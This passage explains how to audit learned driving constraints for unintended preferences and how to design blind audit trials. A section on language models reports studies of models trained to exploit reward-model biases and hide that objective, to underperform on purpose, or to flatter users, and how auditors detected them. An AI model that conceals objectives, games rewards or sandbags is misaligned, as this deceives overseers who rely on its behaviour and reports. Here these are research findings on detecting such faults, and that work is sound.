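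Rebalancing needs no new recordings, but it can't supply behaviour that nobody recorded. If 41 of 3,000 drivers had a clear road, the designers could make them 10% of the data by counting each of them about eight times. The evidence would still come from 41 people, and one eccentric driver would count as eight. If none of the 41 used the right lane, the extra weight would strengthen the false prohibition. New tasks, such as leaving at the next exit, are better because they give drivers a reason to use the right lane, which shows that it is allowed.

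A written rule can also take priority over the learned one. Let $W(x)$ mean that a written rule forbids state $x$, $P(x)$ that a written rule expressly permits it, and $L(x)$ that the learned rule forbids it. The combined rule is

$$\text{forbidden}(x)=W(x)\ \vee\ \big(L(x)\wedge\neg P(x)\big)$$

If the permission $P$ is simply "the car is in the right lane", it cancels every learned prohibition there, including the ones against tailgating and speeding. If the learned rule is a list of clauses, the designers can attach the permission to the lane clause alone. A neural network has no clauses, so the permission must include every other condition the car has to meet, such as a lawful speed and enough distance on all sides.

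A written priority also leaves the fault in the learned rule. The car behaves correctly wherever the permission applies, but the learner's bias may still affect situations that nobody thought to write down.

### Learned rules with exceptions

Some researchers build exceptions into the learning process. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, combine a reinforcement-learning program with ACUITY, a program that generalises examples into readable logical rules. Their method repeats these steps:

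1. Train a simulated car under the current rules.
2. Find an action that is best under the car's current policy but that no expert took in that situation.
3. Let ACUITY turn this example and earlier ones into a general rule.
4. Subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the car breaks the rule, with larger penalties for newer rules.

In a traffic simulator, the method learned to stay on the road and to enter a junction only on green. Deane and Ray then added demonstrations on a larger map where a pothole blocked the road. If both "stay on the road" and "avoid the pothole" were hard constraints, the car could not get past. If breaking either rule only incurs a penalty, the car can briefly leave the road to get around the pothole. For example, if each step off the road loses 5 points, hitting the pothole loses 20 and reaching the goal adds 50, a two-step detour is worthwhile.

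A user can also reject a rule that ACUITY proposes and direct the search towards rules that mention a particular condition, such as being in front of a pothole. The user can supply an unlabelled example that might reveal an exception, too. For the lane clause, a designer could reject the ban on the right lane and ask for a rule that mentions trucks, if the program has a feature for them.

The method has two weaknesses as a remedy for unintended preferences. Step 2 infers prohibitions from missing behaviour, as other learners do, so it can produce the same false prohibitions. The size of a penalty also depends on when the program learned the rule, which is a poor guide to how much the rule matters. If the program learned to avoid the right lane after it learned to keep its distance, the car would tailgate on the left rather than drive on the right.

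The printed pothole rule shows why someone should still read the output. Read the same way as the red-light rule, it forbids every action *except* driving towards the pothole. Either the "not" is a mistake, or the direction it mentions is the way around the pothole.

Deane and Ray's three-page paper illustrates the pothole case with one figure. It reports no violation rates and does not compare learning with and without a person's help, so it shows only that graded rules can work in one small case.

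### Separating taste from prohibition

Another approach is to learn what different drivers like at the same time as what all of them avoid. Shah and colleagues did this in their grid experiment with walkers who preferred grass or rock. The program does not know which walker belongs to which group. It extends Scobee and Sastry's formula to several groups, so that a permitted walk $\tau$ has the probability

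$$P(\tau\mid C)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\,\frac{e^{R_k(\tau)}}{Z_k(C)}$$

where $K$ is the number of groups, $q_k$ is the share of walkers in group $k$, and $R_k$ and $Z_k$ are the reward and the sum from the original formula, calculated with that group's tastes. The program then repeats these steps:

1. For each walk, calculate how probable it is that each group produced it.
2. Adjust each group's tastes so that its expected walks resemble the ones it probably produced.
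3. Forbid unvisited tiles one at a time, much as Scobee and Sastry's program does, until the gain falls below a threshold.

Suppose three equally long routes lead to a goal, over grass, rock and plain ground, and nobody takes the plain one. A program that assumes walkers have no terrain preference predicts that a third of them will take the plain route. Forbidding that route improves the fit by $-\ln(2/3)\approx0.41$, well above a threshold of 0.05. If the program instead models two groups with strong preferences, it predicts that hardly anyone will take the plain route and does not forbid it.

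Shah and colleagues tested how much the groups help by running the program on the same 50 sets of walks with one group and with two. The table gives averages ± standard deviations.

| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.857 ± 0.176 | 0.869 ± 0.157 |
| Recall | 0.935 ± 0.141 | 0.955 ± 0.109 |
| False-prohibition rate | 2.2% ± 2.7 | 2.1% ± 2.6 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0267 ± 0.0376 | 0.0233 ± 0.0324 |

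Using two groups gave slightly better results on every measure, but the differences are tiny compared with the spread. Shah and colleagues claim a statistically significant improvement only in how well the model explains the walks. A single set of preferences for both grass and rock also predicts that people avoid plain ground, which may be why adding a second group helped so little.

As their main result, Shah and colleagues report an error of 0.027 for their method, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier ones, and they present the ability to handle mixed groups as one of its advantages. But the version with one group also has an error of about 0.027, so most of the improvement must come from something else. It may come from learning the walkers' reward, which the better of the two earlier methods takes as given.

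False prohibitions on unvisited tiles remain because step 3 considers every such tile. They were most common with a single recorded walk and became slightly more common when Shah and colleagues spread 20 walks over larger grids. The designers also must choose the number of groups in advance, and the method learns only hard constraints.

For the lane clause, grouping would help most if some drivers used the right lane and others did not. If hurried and patient drivers both avoid trucks, neither group provides the missing trips. The program could still attribute the avoidance to taste, but only if "behind a truck" is one of its features.

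### Checking the repaired rule

A repaired rule needs a test that could reveal a new unwanted preference, and a low violation rate is not such a test. DRIVE, the planner by Geng and colleagues that combines hand-written limits with a learned constraint, illustrates the problem. It gives every change from one state to the next a cost $\phi$, with low costs for changes that look like the experts' driving:

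$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)\ \propto\ e^{-\phi(s_t,\,s_{t+1})}$$

A change counts as a violation if $\phi$ exceeds 0.05. Geng and colleagues trained the model on recordings from one urban junction and tested it on more than 1,000 trips from motorways and roundabouts. They report a violation rate of 0.00% for the learned constraint and take this as evidence that it transfers to new kinds of road.

However, they count violations against the learned constraint. If that constraint wrongly forbade the right lane, a car that never used the lane would score perfectly, as would any car under a constraint that forbids nothing. The three other planners in the comparison also had violation rates between 0% and 0.08%, so the measure hardly distinguishes between methods.

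The paper's training formula could produce an empty constraint. It treats the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1 as a constant, although this factor depends on $\phi$. Taken literally, the formula therefore has its best solution at $\phi=0$ everywhere, which allows everything. The program may handle this correctly, but the reported violation rates cannot show whether it does.

DRIVE's other measures would not reveal a lane preference either. In the version with DRIVE's type of planner, the planned positions differed from the recorded ones by 79 m on average, far more than the width of a lane, which is about 4 m.

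In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose a stricter routine. Simoens also co-authored the motorway rule. Before a repair takes effect, one program looks for new faults near the change, and another repeats tests on a library of behaviour known to be good. An expert then reviews the results and approves or rejects the repair. Malomgré and Simoens prefer local corrections where possible, because changing a neural network's weights can damage what it learned elsewhere.

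They have not tested this routine in experiments, but software developers have long relied on similar *regression tests*. For the motorway rule, the library could include the lawful state with a clear right lane, the paired scenes with a follower at 200 and 300 m, and a queue that requires braking below 74 km/h. After each repair, the auditors would rerun every case on both the formula and newly trained cars. The auditors should also add new cases each time, or the designers may produce a rule that fits only the library.

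Malomgré and Simoens also want to save the expert's time by automatically applying each judgement to similar cases, but this also spreads mistakes. If an expert wrongly approves one case of staying in the middle lane, the program could approve hundreds of similar ones.

### Hiding a known fault from the auditors

An audit that finds nothing may mean that the rule is good or that the audit is weak. The only way to tell is to try the audit on rules whose faults somebody already knows. A blind trial can use the benchmark suggested earlier, in which artificial drivers have a habit as well as a constraint:

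1. An organiser who is not on the audit team prepares the demonstrations. In half of the trials, the drivers have a habit, such as speeding up when someone comes up behind them. In the rest, they only obey the constraint.
2. The learner infers a rule from each set of demonstrations.
3. The organiser checks which rules actually picked up the habit.
4. The auditors receive all the rules in random order, with the standard and a time limit. They don't know which habits the organiser used or how many rules are clean.
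5. For each rule, they say whether it creates an unintended preference and, if so, which one.

Step 3 matters because a learner can ignore a planted habit. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) checked for this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, after planting false clues in medical images and dog photographs. One clue was a hospital tag on the X-rays of one age group. They added the tag to other X-rays and counted how often the model's prediction switched to that age group. They classed a model as faulty if its prediction switched in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if it switched in fewer than 10% for every clue they tested.

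In one study, 200 people used several explanation tools to decide whether they would recommend a model for use. None of the tools helped people reject faulty models that depended on a misleading clue if they did not already know about the clue. Among people who did know, only one tool helped, and only when the clue was visible. Some tools also pointed to a clue in models that did not depend on it. An audit trial should therefore keep the type of fault secret and include rules without faults.

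Choosing between a faulty rule and a clean one is easier than a real audit. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a study in which non-experts had to say which of two programs playing Space Invaders was flawed. Every participant saw both programs with and without explanations, which is a good way to measure whether explanations help. But unlike real auditors, the participants knew there was a flaw to find, and they could be right half the time by guessing.

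Suppose the auditors examine 20 rules with a planted preference and 20 clean ones:

| | Auditors report a preference | Auditors report none |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted** | 14 | 6 |
| **Clean** | 3 | 17 |

The auditors detected 70% of the planted preferences and raised false alarms on 15% of the clean rules. With only 20 rules of each kind, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 36%. A report should give these ranges. A detection should count only if the auditors named the right preference, since otherwise they could score well by voicing a vague suspicion about every rule.

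The organiser can also vary how common the habit is. Ceccon and colleagues did this with biased data, varying the share of altered examples from none to all while keeping the test data clean. In a driving trial, a quarter, half or all of the artificial drivers could have the habit. The results would show how common a habit has to be before the auditors notice it.

### Blind audits of language models

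Researchers have run trials of this kind on language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit 52 biases planted in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it. Three of the four succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). Kocher, West and colleagues report in *Diff Mining* (2026) that even tens of hours of work were not enough for every team to succeed.

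The exercise included no harmless models, so a team that suspected every model of having a hidden objective would have been right. The result therefore can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added harmless models to the audit. One team prepared five language models, two of which performed worse on some tests than they could. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits of speech. A second team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were. A referee enforced the rules, which barred this team from comparing the models with each other because a real auditor usually has only one to examine. To win, the auditors had to put the probability of underperformance at 90% or more for every underperforming model and at 50% or less for every harmless one, and give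 understandable evidence for each accusation.

| | Without training the models | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 more |
| Faulty models found | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Harmless models accused | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Correct verdicts | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the auditors were confident in clearing only one model for use, and it was one of the two faulty ones. Being allowed to train the models helped them catch it, because its results improved sharply after a single worked example. But they also dropped their correct suspicion of the other faulty model. Taylor and colleagues note that detection rates can't be estimated from one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice round. They also give little weight to methods that worked only after the answers were known, which is a good rule for any audit trial.

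AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the test as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the model being examined to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the models' internal workings helped less. Some of them turned up relevant evidence, but the agent often failed to make use of it.

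The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and been trained more strongly to conceal it. A trial for constraint audits should therefore plant its habits through demonstrations, as in the steps above. Inserting a clause into the finished formula by hand could make the fault unrealistically easy to spot.

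The scoring in AuditBench is generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. In an ordinary audit, the wrong guesses would be false alarms. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the test does not measure false alarms on models without one.

A later method from Kocher and colleagues compares a model before and after its final training and lists the words that became more likely, even in unrelated texts. On the model with 52 biases, this pointed to more than a third of them without any targeted questions. Auditors of a driving rule could similarly compare cars trained with and without the rule, over a wide range of scenes, before looking for anything in particular.

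*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports both rates that a trial needs. It trained a language model to take on an alternate personality that reports problems in the model's own answers. On a model from the 2025 exercise, the method detected 96.6% of the bad answers and passed 95.3% of the good ones. Half of the test answers were bad, so about 95% of its warnings were justified. If only one answer in a hundred were bad, the same rates would make just 17% of the warnings justified. The organiser of a trial likewise chooses the share of faulty rules, so auditors should not assume that their warnings will be right as often in real work.

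These exercises are useful to constraint auditors mainly for their design. The detection rates could be quite different for a formula with 16 clauses, which is easier to inspect than a language model and which nobody has trained to hide anything.

### What the audit report should record

Another team should be able to repeat the audit from the report alone. It needs to contain:

- **The standard**, with its date, its authors and every later change. For the motorway rule, this includes the number of seconds that "now and then" stands for.
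- **The data**, including sites, dates, traffic, vehicle types, the number of independent drivers and the treatment of missing vehicles. Ceccon and colleagues suggest a *data bias profile*, a set of measured biases, which is more informative than a general description.
- **The rule**, as the file that the training program used, with the definition of every feature, the reward and the budget.
- **The clauses examined**, with the verdict on each and the states that prove a disagreement. The report should also list the clauses that nobody examined.
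- **The tests**, with the number of scenes and trained cars, the size of each effect and the tests that found nothing.
- **The repairs**, with their causes, their costs and the results of the repeated tests.
- **The audit's own record**, meaning its detection and false-alarm rates in blind trials, with their ranges.
- **Open findings**, with the name of whoever has to decide them. In the motorway case, one of these is where the road edge lies.

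The report should also state which changes make its conclusions out of date.

| Change | Why the rule needs a new audit |
|---|---|
| A sensor with a range of 100 m | The clauses for the second lane would always apply |
| Roads with a hard shoulder on the map | The edge distances would refer to different lanes |
| A country that drives on the left | "Right lane" would mean the overtaking lane |
| A vehicle with weaker brakes | Learned gaps may be too short |
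| An amended traffic law | The standard itself would change |
| New recordings or a retrained learner | Deleted clauses may return |
| A new reward or budget | The same clauses may lead to different behaviour |

Designers are most likely to overlook the last of these, because the rule itself stays the same. If a car earns no reward for saving time, a ban on the overtaking lane may have no visible effect on its driving. If its owners later reward it for arriving early, the same ban may make it follow a truck as closely as the rule allows.
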